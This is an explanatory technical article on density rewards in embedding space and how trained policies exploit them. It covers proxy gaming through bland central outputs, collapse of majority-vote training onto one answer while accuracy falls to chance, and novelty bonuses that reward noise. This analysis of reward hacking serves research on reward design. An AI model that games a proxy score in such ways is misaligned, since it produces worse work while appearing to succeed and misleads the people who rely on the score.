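# How trained policies game rewards based on density in embedding space

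## Embeddings, density estimates and the rewards built from them

A density reward scores a machine-learning model's output during training by how closely it resembles a collection of known examples. A neural network first turns the output, which may be a text, an image or the state of a robot, into a list of numbers. A statistical method then estimates how dense the examples are around that list. The method needs no one to grade the output and no written rule for right and wrong, so it suits tasks that lack such a rule, such as translation and open-ended writing. However, a poor output can also lie in a dense region, and training moves the model toward whatever scores well.

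### Outputs as vectors

The network is called an encoder, and the list of numbers, a vector, is the output's embedding. Developers train encoders to give similar inputs nearby vectors, so two paraphrases of a sentence should be close together, while a recipe and a lease should be far apart. Real embeddings contain many numbers. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) lists 2,048 for the image encoder Inception-v3, 4,096 for the newer DINOv3 and 1,024 for the audio encoder CLAP. A language model can also serve as an encoder. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) averages the activations of the model's last layer over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, then rescales the average to length one.

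Closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ usually means either ordinary straight-line distance or cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors, $\cos(u,v)$, equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so both measures give the same nearest neighbors.

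The reference set is the data whose embeddings define where density is high. It might contain expert demonstrations, human writing, the answers a model gave before training, or the other answers it is giving now. The same formula rewards very different things depending on which data is used.

### Training a policy on a reward

A policy is the model under training, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities: $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ given the prompt or situation $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number attached to each output, and training looks for parameters that make its average as high as possible. Policy-gradient methods do this by trial. The policy produces some outputs, the reward function scores them, and an update makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. *Sparsity Curse* (2026)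 gives the standard formula for the direction of that update:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward and $b(x)$ is a baseline, for instance the mean score of several outputs for the same prompt.

The formula uses the reward but not its gradient, so a policy needs no access to the inside of the encoder and can reinforce only the outputs it happens to sample. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) instead trains image generators by gradient descent through the encoder, so the generator gets exact information about which changes would improve the score. An attacker searching for an input that fools an encoder may have the same information and needs to succeed only once. Evidence from generators and attackers shows that a flaw exists, but not whether a policy would find it by sampling.

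The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the frozen model it started from, is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities and grows as $\pi$ assigns more probability to outputs that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Many training runs subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing any parameters.

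### Three estimates of density

Let the reference set contain $N$ embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ in $d$ dimensions, and let $z$ be the embedding of a new output. A fitted Gaussian summarizes the whole set by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how far the data spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. Its log density falls with the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$:

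$$\log \hat p(z) = -\tfrac12 D^2(z)+\text{const}, \qquad D^2(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

This is the distance from the mean in units of the data's spread in each direction, so a step counts for more in a direction where the data vary little.

A kernel density estimate keeps every reference point. It places a small bump of width $h$, the bandwidth, on each one and averages their heights at $z$:

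$$\hat p(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-x_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The nearest-neighbor estimate instead grows a ball around $z$ until it contains $k$ reference points. If the radius at that moment is $r_k(z)$, and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one, then

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{N\,V_d\,r_k(z)^d}$$

A small radius means high density. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that the approximation treats the density as uniform inside the ball.

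In a two-dimensional example, the four reference points are (0, 0) and (0, 2) on the left and (4, 0) and (4, 2) on the right. Their mean is (2, 1), their variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and their covariance is zero. With $h=1$ and $k=2$, the results for three candidate outputs are as follows.

| Embedding of the output | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian density | Kernel density | Distance to 2nd neighbor | Nearest-neighbor density |
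|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), within the left pair | 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 1.00 | 0.159 |
| (2, 1), in the gap | 0 | 0.080 | 0.013 | 2.24 | 0.032 |
| (8, 1), far to the right | 9 | 0.0009 | 0.00002 | 4.12 | 0.009 |

For example, the squared distances from (0, 1) to the reference points are 1, 1, 17 and 17. The four bumps average 0.303 before scaling, and dividing by $2\pi$ gives a density estimate of 0.048.

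All three estimates mark (8, 1) as an outlier, but they differ on the gap at (2, 1), where there is no data. The Gaussian peaks there, while the kernel estimate makes the left pair 3.7 times as dense as the gap and the nearest-neighbor estimate makes it five times as dense. With the bandwidth widened from 1 to 3, the kernel estimate also ranks the gap first, at 0.0134 against 0.0118. A policy trained on these scores would therefore head for different places depending on the estimator and its bandwidth.

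### From an estimate to a reward

A program can often check answers in mathematics and code. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that many instruction-following tasks have no single exact check, since a response may meet some requirements and miss others. The usual substitute is a preference model, a network trained on human comparisons of answers. A density reward doesn't need these labels because it is built from examples alone.

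The clearest case comes from robotics. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, start from one expert episode, which shows the robot's states but not the actions behind them, and a large stock of mostly mediocre recordings without rewards. Their encoder is part of a diffusion model, a network that learned to remove noise from stretches of recorded movement. Each stretch earns a reward from its $m$ nearest expert embeddings $x_k$, with a scale factor $\sigma$:

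$$r(z)=-\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log\!\left(1+\frac{\|z-x_k\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The reward uses a logarithm because, in the nearest-neighbor estimate, log density falls in proportion to log distance. Raising the reward therefore approximately raises the log density of the expert's states at the states the policy visits. The added 1 keeps the logarithm stable near zero. With $m=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the three outputs in the table would earn −0.69, −1.17 and −1.63. On a simulated four-legged robot, when the stock contained no expert recordings, policies trained on this reward scored 124, compared with 93 for policies trained with the same reward at every step.

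The reference set can also be the policy's own answers. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted majority voting to translation and summarization, where two good answers seldom match word for word. They sampled 64 answers per question, removed outliers by clustering, and scored each remaining answer by its average cosine similarity to the others. They mostly trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they reversed the pairs, the models nearly always ended up worse than before training, which is decent evidence that the score carries information about quality. When they used the score directly as a policy-gradient reward, the results were competitive on average but varied noticeably from run to run.

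A density estimate can also supply a penalty to subtract from another reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) fits a Gaussian to embeddings of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning, then lowers a learned preference score by a multiple of each new answer's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian.

A novelty reward flips the sign and rewards low density. It gives an agent that rarely receives a task reward another reason to explore. Aubret and colleagues describe the basic form as $-\log\hat p(z)$ and a common variant as the logarithm of one plus the mean distance to the nearest neighbors. In the example, where the two nearest points are always equally far away, that variant gives 0.69, 1.17 and 1.63, which is the robot reward with its sign flipped. In practice, the neighbors come from the agent's own past. *Decoupling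 Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tests a bonus equal to an answer's mean cosine distance from its 16 nearest neighbors among the 4,096 latest correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) likewise rewards novelty only when the answer is correct, because there is no limit to the number of new wrong answers.

Scoring each output alone cannot express a demand about proportions, such as "half of the images should show dogs". A distribution-level reward tries to, by paying each output for what it does to the resemblance between the whole set of outputs and the reference set. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, do this for language models. If $\phi(y)$ is the embedding of a human-written continuation and $\phi(\hat y_j)$ that of the $j$-th of $n$ sampled ones, the basic reward is

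$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y)\;-\;\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_i)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the human text, and the second penalizes similarity to the model's other samples. A model trained with a rescaled version of this reward on raw Python files, which have no tests, solved 52.4 percent of benchmark problems with one sampled attempt. Ordinary supervised training on the same files gave 46.7 percent.

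*Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to train a policy that chooses the order in which a frozen image generator fills in a picture. The reward for each image is the amount by which adding it to the generated set would reduce the Fréchet distance, which compares two sets of embeddings using only their means and covariances. The same image can receive different rewards at different points in training because the generated set changes.

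### Four ways for the score and the quality to part

All these scores are proxies for the true reward, which is the quality the designer wants. A policy games the proxy when training raises the proxy while the true reward stalls or falls. According to Miao and colleagues, both usually rise together early in a language model's training, but later the policy exploits the proxy's flaws and its answers become redundant or overcautious. With embedding-based rewards, the proxy can diverge from the true reward at several points between the output and its score.

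The objective may have the wrong optimum even if the encoder and density estimate are perfect. Suppose people translate a sentence one way 60 percent of the time and another way 40 percent of the time, and the reward for each translation is its frequency. A policy that reproduces the human mix gets an average reward of $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, while one that always gives the more common translation gets 0.60. Average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so shifting probability to lower-reward outputs never increases it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that training language models for expected reward can put much of the probability on single outputs.

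The estimator also discards information about the reference points, which is why the Gaussian scores the empty gap too highly. Distribution-level rewards can have the same problem. A policy that always produced the point (2, 1) would exactly match the mean of the four reference points. Jelassi and colleagues prove that matching means recovers the full distribution if the embedding is rich enough, but they call it a hypothesis that their embeddings come close to meeting this condition.

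High dimensionality is also a problem because distances between points become more similar. Two points drawn at random from a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions are nearly always between 62 and 66 apart, so small chance differences decide which points count as neighbors. Real embeddings have more structure than random noise, which weakens the effect. But Salvy and colleagues still find that the embedding spaces researchers use to evaluate generators contain hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others.

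Finally, the encoder may place an output in a region that does not match its content. Such an output is adversarial, whereas a degenerate output is embedded correctly and satisfies the reward by being generic, repetitive or padded. Misplacement can also occur without an attack. On a door-opening task with a robot hand, the policy of Qu and colleagues scored 11, compared with 101 for a rival method. They suspect that their embeddings reflect the phase of the task more strongly than success at it, so a failed attempt may lie close to another attempt at the same phase and far from a successful one at a different phase.

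Telling these sources apart in a real training run is hard. Erbach and colleagues checked their policy with five encoders that the reward had not used. The Fréchet distance fell from 4.09 to 2.78 under the reward's encoder, and from 13.69 to 13.28 on the combined score from the other five. The scales differ, so the two drops are only loosely comparable, but the improvement was not confined to one encoder. This check can catch an encoder's errors. It is much less useful for detecting what means and covariances leave out, because the combined score also uses means and covariances.

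## Why the output with the highest density is often a poor one

A density reward pulls the policy toward the output where the estimated density is highest. That output can differ greatly from a typical member of the reference set. As in the earlier translation example, a policy that always produces a top-scoring output is optimal, because average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Adding a KL penalty changes which policy is optimal.

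When the reward is a log density, the average splits into two parts. Let $q$ be the distribution of the policy's embeddings and $p$ the estimated density of the reference set. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(z)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how spread out it is. A policy can raise the left side by making its outputs resemble the reference set, as the designer intends, or by making them less varied. Even a policy that matched the reference set perfectly could usually gain by narrowing its range. The robot-imitation reward of Qu and colleagues has this property. They set out to match the expert's distribution of states, but they minimize a cross-entropy, which is the left side with its sign reversed.

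Whether optimizing for density does harm depends on how good the outputs are where the density peaks. If a question has one correct answer and most of the reference set gives it, the peak is the right target. An essay prompt has no single correct answer, and the most central essay may be dull. The policy must also find the peak by sampling during training.

### Where the density peaks and where the samples lie

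Suppose the reference embeddings follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, a common size for text encoders. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, so the squared distance from the center averages 768, and a typical sample lies about $\sqrt{768}\approx 27.7$ from the center. The distance varies little, with about 95 percent of samples between 26.3 and 29.1.

The log density at distance $r$ from the center is $-r^2/2$ plus a constant, so it peaks at the center. It is $768/2=384$ nats (natural-log units) higher there than at a typical sample, which makes the density about $10^{167}$ times higher.

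Random draws from this Gaussian practically never land near the center, even though the density is highest there, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 768 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{768}$, or about $10^{231}$, while moving from the typical distance to half of it raises the density by a factor of only $10^{125}$. A search for the highest density, however, leads to the center. A penalty based on Mahalanobis distance, like the one Miao and colleagues subtract from a preference score, is also larger for a typical answer than for an answer at the exact mean.

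Nearest-neighbor estimates also favor the center, because two samples are usually about 39.2 apart but the center is only 27.7 from each of them. A kernel density estimate with a narrow bandwidth instead peaks at each reference point, so the best-scoring output is a copy of a reference example. With a million reference points, the center scores higher than the copies once the bandwidth exceeds about 5.2.

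Many systems rescale embeddings to length one, which puts them on a sphere and rules out the center. If the reference embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, the density is the same everywhere and the reward carries no information. If they cluster around a mean direction $\mu$, the density peaks at $\mu$. A standard model of such a cluster, the von Mises–Fisher distribution, has log density $\kappa\cos(u,\mu)$ plus a constant, where $\kappa$ sets how tight the cluster is. If samples have an average cosine similarity of $\rho$ with $\mu$, then in a large number of dimensions $d$ the log density at $\mu$ exceeds a typical sample's by

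$$\kappa(1-\rho)\approx \frac{d\rho}{1+\rho}$$

For $d=768$ and $\rho=0.5$, the gap in log density between the mean direction and a typical sample is 256 nats. Average cosine similarity, the score that Jiang and colleagues use for translations and summaries, is also highest at the mean direction. An output there has an average similarity of $\rho=0.5$ with samples from this cluster, compared with $\rho^2=0.25$ between two samples.

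These calculations assume a single smooth cluster. Real reference sets have several clusters and vary along far fewer directions than the encoder has dimensions. In the Gaussian case, the gap in nats is half the number of dimensions, so a set that varied along only ten directions would have a gap of 5 nats instead of 384.

We can only guess what text would sit near the center of a reference set. Averaging the embeddings cancels whatever distinguishes the texts and keeps what they share. Essays on many subjects may share little beyond tone, length and format, so the text near their center might be a fluent essay that commits to nothing, saying only that the question is important, that there are several views, and that a balanced approach is needed. If the texts all answer one question, the center may instead be a fair summary of what most of them agree on. There may also be no text with an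 embedding near the center, since encoders may use only a small part of the available space. The optimum would then be whichever text comes closest, and that text might be meaningless. A researcher could test these guesses by computing the mean embedding of a large collection and searching for the texts nearest to it.

### Likelihood in older generative models

Earlier evidence about peaks comes from the probabilities that generative models assign directly to text and images, without a separate encoder. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation makes a language model repeat itself. Human writing regularly includes words to which the model assigns low probability. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used exact search on a translation model and found that the most probable translation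 was empty for about half of the sentences.

Developers of open-ended text generators responded by sampling instead of maximizing. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws each word from the smallest set of candidates whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. This changes how a model picks words without changing the probabilities it assigns to them. Training on a density reward reintroduces maximization by adjusting the model's parameters to produce higher-density outputs.

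*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) reports a related problem with images. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. The explanation resembles the Gaussian calculation. The house-number images have similar average pixel values but vary less, so they lie closer to the peak.

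In a 2019 follow-up, Nalisnick and others proposed testing for typicality, which flags an input if its log likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. In the 768-dimensional example, the log density of samples has a standard deviation of about 20 nats, so the center, 384 nats above the average, would fail the test. A reward could similarly favor a typical log density over a high one, but a policy could still score well by repeating one typical output.

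### Rewarding agreement with the majority

For questions with short final answers, the share of samples that give an answer acts as its density. Majority-vote training draws many answers from the policy to an unlabeled question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the samples that match it. Because the policy's own answers are the reference set, the most common answer's share grows as training proceeds. Researchers have trained language models this way, so there is direct evidence of what happens when a policy is rewarded for giving its own most common answer.

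Rewarding the majority answer often helps. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) trained seven language models on mathematics and science questions. Majority-vote rewards raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points over 42 combinations of model and benchmark. They attribute this to the models' errors being scattered, so even when the majority answer is wrong, many other wrong answers differ from it and earn no reward. The method fails when a model consistently makes the same mistake, because the wrong answer then wins the vote and training suppresses the correct ones.

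A weak majority is especially risky. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, use a common policy-gradient method that rescales rewards within each group of samples. If a fraction $f$ of the group agrees with the majority, each agreeing sample gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

When rewards are normalized within each group of samples, a sample that matches the majority answer gets an advantage of 0.5 if 80 percent agree and 2 if only 20 percent do, so each such sample counts most when the vote is least reliable. On the Minerva benchmark, majority-vote training with 32 candidate answers per question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 10.1 to 14.5 percent before its accuracy degraded significantly. An alternative method reached 41.6 percent. It gives positive rewards only when the leading answer has at least 37.5 percent of the samples and a clear lead, and it penalizes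 rare answers given with high uncertainty. The outcome depends on the model as well as the questions, since plain majority voting raised a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 21.4 to 31.6 percent on the same benchmark.

Wrong majorities explain errors on individual questions, but not why some models end up giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) observed this collapse in language models, and He and colleagues (2026) found that training stayed stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites both studies and offers a mathematical model of why the number of problems matters.

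Each problem in the model has two possible answers, plus and minus. Let $p$ be the probability of plus and $z=\log(p/(1-p))$ its logit. With three samples per update, the average push on the logit is

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so a problem trained alone settles on whichever answer it favored at the start. In a neural network, however, problems share parameters. Ding writes the logit of problem $i$ as $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$, where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ moves all problems toward the same answer, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. With $N$ problems and step size $\eta$, the logits change on average at the rate

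$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. If half of the problems lean each way, the pushes on $v$ cancel. Chance differences in sampling then disturb the balance slightly. The disturbance grows while enough problems remain undecided, which in the simplest case means a $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79. Meanwhile, each problem becomes more certain at a rate proportional to $1/N$, because a larger training set means fewer visits to each problem. Adding problems therefore gives the shared shift more time to grow.

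Over this period the logarithm of the shift increases by

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a)}$$

where $a$ is the size of the initial logits and $F^\star\approx0.096$ is the largest possible push. Simulated runs collapse once $\Lambda$ exceeds roughly 2.6. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $a=0.5$, which corresponds to 62 percent confidence, that puts the threshold at about 506 problems, close to the 536 that Ding measured in simulation. In collapsing runs, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 percent to 50 percent, the level of guessing.

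Ding also trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. A version designed so that parameter changes could not push all answers the same way never collapsed, and adding a shared bias brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory predicted the network's behavior much less accurately than it predicted the simulations. In one setting where measurements before training indicated almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. A bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

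A density reward that uses one reference set for every prompt might be more vulnerable to gaming. All prompts would share the same peak, so their updates to the shared parameters would align from the start instead of initially cancelling out. This extension of Ding's account is conjecture.

### Kernel choice in imitation rewards

The kernel, which converts distance into reward, affects how strongly a policy prefers the middle of the reference set. Qu and colleagues compared their logarithmic kernel, $-\log(1+d/\sigma)$, with a Gaussian one. They rescale embeddings to length one, so every distance $d$ lies between 0 and 2. The Gaussian kernel gave expert movement rewards close to 1 and mediocre movement rewards not far below. The logarithmic kernel spread the rewards out. It also led to more stable training and better policies in the two tasks for which they show this comparison, a simulated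 walker and a simulated hopper.

Suppose the Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, with $\sigma=1$. Moving an output from 0.2 to 0.1 away from an expert example then raises the Gaussian reward by 0.015 and the logarithmic reward by 0.087, because the Gaussian flattens out close to the example, where the logarithm is steepest.

The two kernels can also rank a compromise between behaviors differently. Suppose two expert embeddings on the sphere are 1 unit apart, and the reward averages the kernel over both.

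| Embedding of the output | Logarithmic reward | Gaussian reward |
|---|---|---|
| On one of the expert embeddings | −0.35 | 0.80 |
| Halfway between them | −0.42 | 0.87 |

The Gaussian kernel gives a higher density to the point halfway between two expert embeddings than to either embedding, even though that point may correspond to nothing an expert would do. The logarithmic kernel gives a higher density to the real examples. But with ten expert embeddings that are all a distance of 1 from each other, the density is higher in the middle under both kernels, so the logarithmic kernel weakens the pull toward the middle without removing it.

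The robot experiments test this pull only mildly. Qu and colleagues trained on fixed recordings and, in their main runs, penalized departures from the recorded actions, with a larger penalty where the reward was high. With an unweighted penalty, the score on one door-opening task fell from 101 to 58, although two of the eight tasks in that comparison scored slightly better. The results therefore depend partly on the penalty and do not show how a policy trained on the density reward alone would behave.

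### Matching the distribution instead of maximizing density

Changing the kernel leaves the average reward linear in the policy's probabilities. A more thorough reply is to reward the policy for reproducing the distribution of the reference set, which Jelassi and colleagues attempt with energy-based fine-tuning. For each prompt, they minimize the squared distance between the mean embedding of the policy's outputs, $m_\pi$, and that of human continuations, $m_p$:

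$$\|m_\pi-m_p\|^2=\|m_\pi\|^2-2\,m_\pi\cdot m_p+\|m_p\|^2,\qquad m_\pi=\sum_{\hat y}\pi(\hat y\mid x)\,\phi(\hat y)$$

The last term of the expansion does not depend on the policy. Differentiating the others with respect to the probability of an output $\hat y$, and reversing the sign because training lowers the loss, gives the reward

$$r(\hat y)=2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot m_p-2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot m_\pi$$

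Estimating $m_p$ from one human continuation and $m_\pi$ from the policy's other samples gives the formula introduced earlier. The first term is the alignment term. The second, the diversity term, lowers an output's reward as the policy produces more outputs like it. Because the reward now depends on the policy, the best policy can be a mixture.

In the earlier example of a 60–40 split between two translations, suppose their embeddings are perpendicular and have length one. If the policy chooses the common translation with probability $q$, the rewards are $1.2-2q$ for the common one and $0.8-2(1-q)$ for the other. At $q=1$ the rewards are −0.8 and 0.8, so training makes the rarer translation more likely. The rewards are equal at $q=0.6$, where the policy matches the human split.

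Multiplying the diversity term by a factor $\alpha$ below 1 raises the common translation's share to $q=0.5+0.1/\alpha$. Halving the term raises it to 70 percent, and at $\alpha=0.2$ or below the policy never gives the other translation.

Jelassi and colleagues tested the method on coding with Qwen2.5 1.5B and on translation with Llama 3.2 1B. The encoder was a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy wrote four continuations from each of many points in each training text, using eight tokens per continuation for code and four for translation. Training used no KL penalty. The researchers compared the result with ordinary supervised training and with reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing unit tests and translations for word overlap with a reference.

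| Training | Coding, one attempt | Coding, best of 16 | Cross-entropy on held-out code | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.644 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.717 |
| Reinforcement learning on task score | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.697 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.725 |

These are the best results for each method without a preliminary round of supervised training. Lower cross-entropy means better prediction of human-written solutions. Some energy-based runs also included the ordinary supervised loss, but cross-entropy still fell to about 0.25 in runs without it. Matching embeddings therefore improved the model on a measure that does not use embeddings. This is strong evidence against gaming at this scale and length of training.

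The diversity term used in the main runs is narrower than the formula suggests. All of these runs whitened the embeddings, a rescaling meant to stop a few directions from dominating. With four samples in thousands of dimensions, whitening makes any two different samples perpendicular, however similar their meaning. According to an appendix, an output that appears once among the four gets no diversity penalty, one that appears twice gets a penalty of 1.33, and one that appears four times gets a penalty of 2. Exact repeats are probably common in such short samples, so the term can discourage collapse onto a single string, but it does not discourage four paraphrases of the same bland remark.

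Jelassi and colleagues also tried reducing the diversity term to half strength and to zero. Without the supervised loss, cross-entropy fell during training at full strength but rose at both lower settings. Removing the term also made translations worse. The appendix is inconsistent about the embedding-matching loss in the coding runs: the text describes a faster fall with a weaker term, but a figure caption describes a rise when the term is absent. With enough of the supervised loss added, cross-entropy fell at similar speeds at all three strengths of the diversity term. The term thus helps preserve the distribution, but supervised training can provide much of the same benefit. The damage to coding accuracy was modest, much less than the total collapse that the two-translation calculation gives for an optimal policy.

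Jelassi and colleagues conclude from their proof about sufficiently rich embeddings that a model cannot game the objective. The conclusion is true but nearly circular, because "sufficiently rich" means that equal mean embeddings imply equal distributions. No embedding with a few thousand numbers can meet this condition exactly for all distributions over eight-token texts. A vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{41}$ such texts, and a few thousand equations cannot determine that many probabilities. For any distribution that gives every text a nonzero probability, infinitely many others have exactly the same mean embedding.

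A poor output with high density matters in practice only if training finds it. The gains do not seem to have come from richer encoders, since replacing the encoder with a 7-billion-parameter model produced similar results, and giving the encoder random weights made them only modestly worse. Those results fit a reward that works partly by recognizing exact matches and repeats, which even a random network can do.

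## Rewarding low density: novelty and diversity bonuses

A novelty reward favors low density, which removes the incentive to produce dull responses near the center. But few unusual outputs are also good. The text encoder in several of the experiments below maps each response to a point in a 384-dimensional space. If a million good responses were scattered through that space, less than one part in $10^{19}$ of all directions would have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any of them. Real texts fill only a small part of the space, so the true imbalance is smaller, but distance alone still cannot distinguish an original answer from an irrelevant one.

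If the density estimate comes from the policy's own recent outputs, the average of $-\log\hat p(z)$ is roughly the entropy of the policy's embeddings. The average reward is therefore highest when outputs are spread evenly over everything the encoder can tell apart, including nonsense.

### Exploration and the pull of random noise

Nearest-neighbor novelty rewards come from work on agents that explore games and control simulated bodies without a task reward. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo et al., 2021) introduces RE3, which encodes images with a network that keeps its random starting weights and applies the logarithmic novelty reward to the distance to the $k$-th nearest past observation. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) introduces APT, which trains the encoder on the agent's own images and averages over several neighbors.

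Distance works reasonably well here because the simulator's physics limit what the agent can reach, though a simulated walker can still fall over in new ways. A language model has no comparable limit, since it can write any string.

Even in simulators, randomness can trap a curious agent. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for observations it failed to predict. When they put a television in its maze and let it change the channel, its progress toward the goal slowed drastically. A nearest-neighbor reward has a similar weakness if the encoder preserves the noise. With $n$ past observations that vary along $m$ independent directions, the distance to the nearest one shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/m}$. For positions in a room, which vary along two directions, a hundred times more observations cut the distance to a tenth, so the reward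 for exploring the room shrinks. For noise that varies along 300 directions, the same increase cuts the distance by only 1.5 percent.

### Rewarding the volume that answers span

For language models, researchers usually compare an answer with others to the same prompt. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which samples $k$ answers and rescales their embeddings to length one. It then computes a matrix $L$ of their similarities, $L_{ij}=\phi(y_i)\cdot\phi(y_j)$, and measures diversity by the determinant of $L$.

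For two answers with cosine similarity $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, the squared area of the parallelogram that their embeddings span. Each further answer multiplies the determinant by the squared distance between that answer's embedding and the nearest weighted combination of the earlier ones, giving a squared volume. The determinant is zero if any answer's embedding is a weighted combination of the others, as when two answers are duplicates.

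Average pairwise distance lacks this property, as four arrangements of four answers show. Cosine distance here is one minus cosine similarity.

| Arrangement of the four embeddings | Mean cosine distance | $\det L$ | $\log\det(L+I)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two identical pairs, at right angles to each other | 0.67 | 0 | 2.20 |
| All different, with similarity 1/3 between any two | 0.67 | 0.59 | 2.63 |
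| All at right angles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.77 |

Mean distance gives two repeated answers the same score as four moderately different ones. If the policy also receives a quality reward, that reward breaks the tie and may well favor repeating the two best answers.

Chen and colleagues tested this by training models to recommend a city and give a reason, then sampling each model 100 times. Plain GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares rewards within a group of samples, produced Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With average pairwise distance as the bonus, New Orleans appeared 48 times and Asheville 37, and the rest were Budapest and Barcelona. With the determinant, eleven cities appeared, but Budapest, Chiang Mai and New Orleans made up 86 of the 100 samples, and seven cities appeared once each. The chance that two random samples name different cities is 6 percent under plain GRPO,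 62 percent under pairwise distance and 71 percent under the determinant. On this single prompt, the determinant produced nearly three times as many cities as pairwise distance but raised this chance by only nine percentage points.

The logarithm of the determinant falls without limit as two answers become identical, which makes training unstable. DQO therefore adds the identity matrix $I$, with a weight $\gamma$ that is normally 1. An answer's bonus is the amount by which it raises the result:

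$$b_i=\alpha\log\frac{\det(L+\gamma I)}{\det(L_{-i}+\gamma I)}$$

Here $L_{-i}$ is the matrix without answer $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity against quality. Suppose three answers in a group of four are identical. With $\alpha=\gamma=1$, the fourth earns 0.22 if it copies them and 0.69 if its embedding is at right angles to theirs, so novelty adds at most 0.47 over copying.

Weakening the identity term raises that figure. Chen and colleagues varied both weights in experiments on Dolly, a set of general instructions. During training, they divide the quality reward by an empirical maximum, so the best responses score about 1. The third column below is a calculation for three identical answers, and the rest are their results. The fourth column is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct.

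| $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Extra pay for a new direction | Distinct sequences | Quality of one response | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 6.47 | 8.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 6.31 | 8.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 6.04 | 8.75 |
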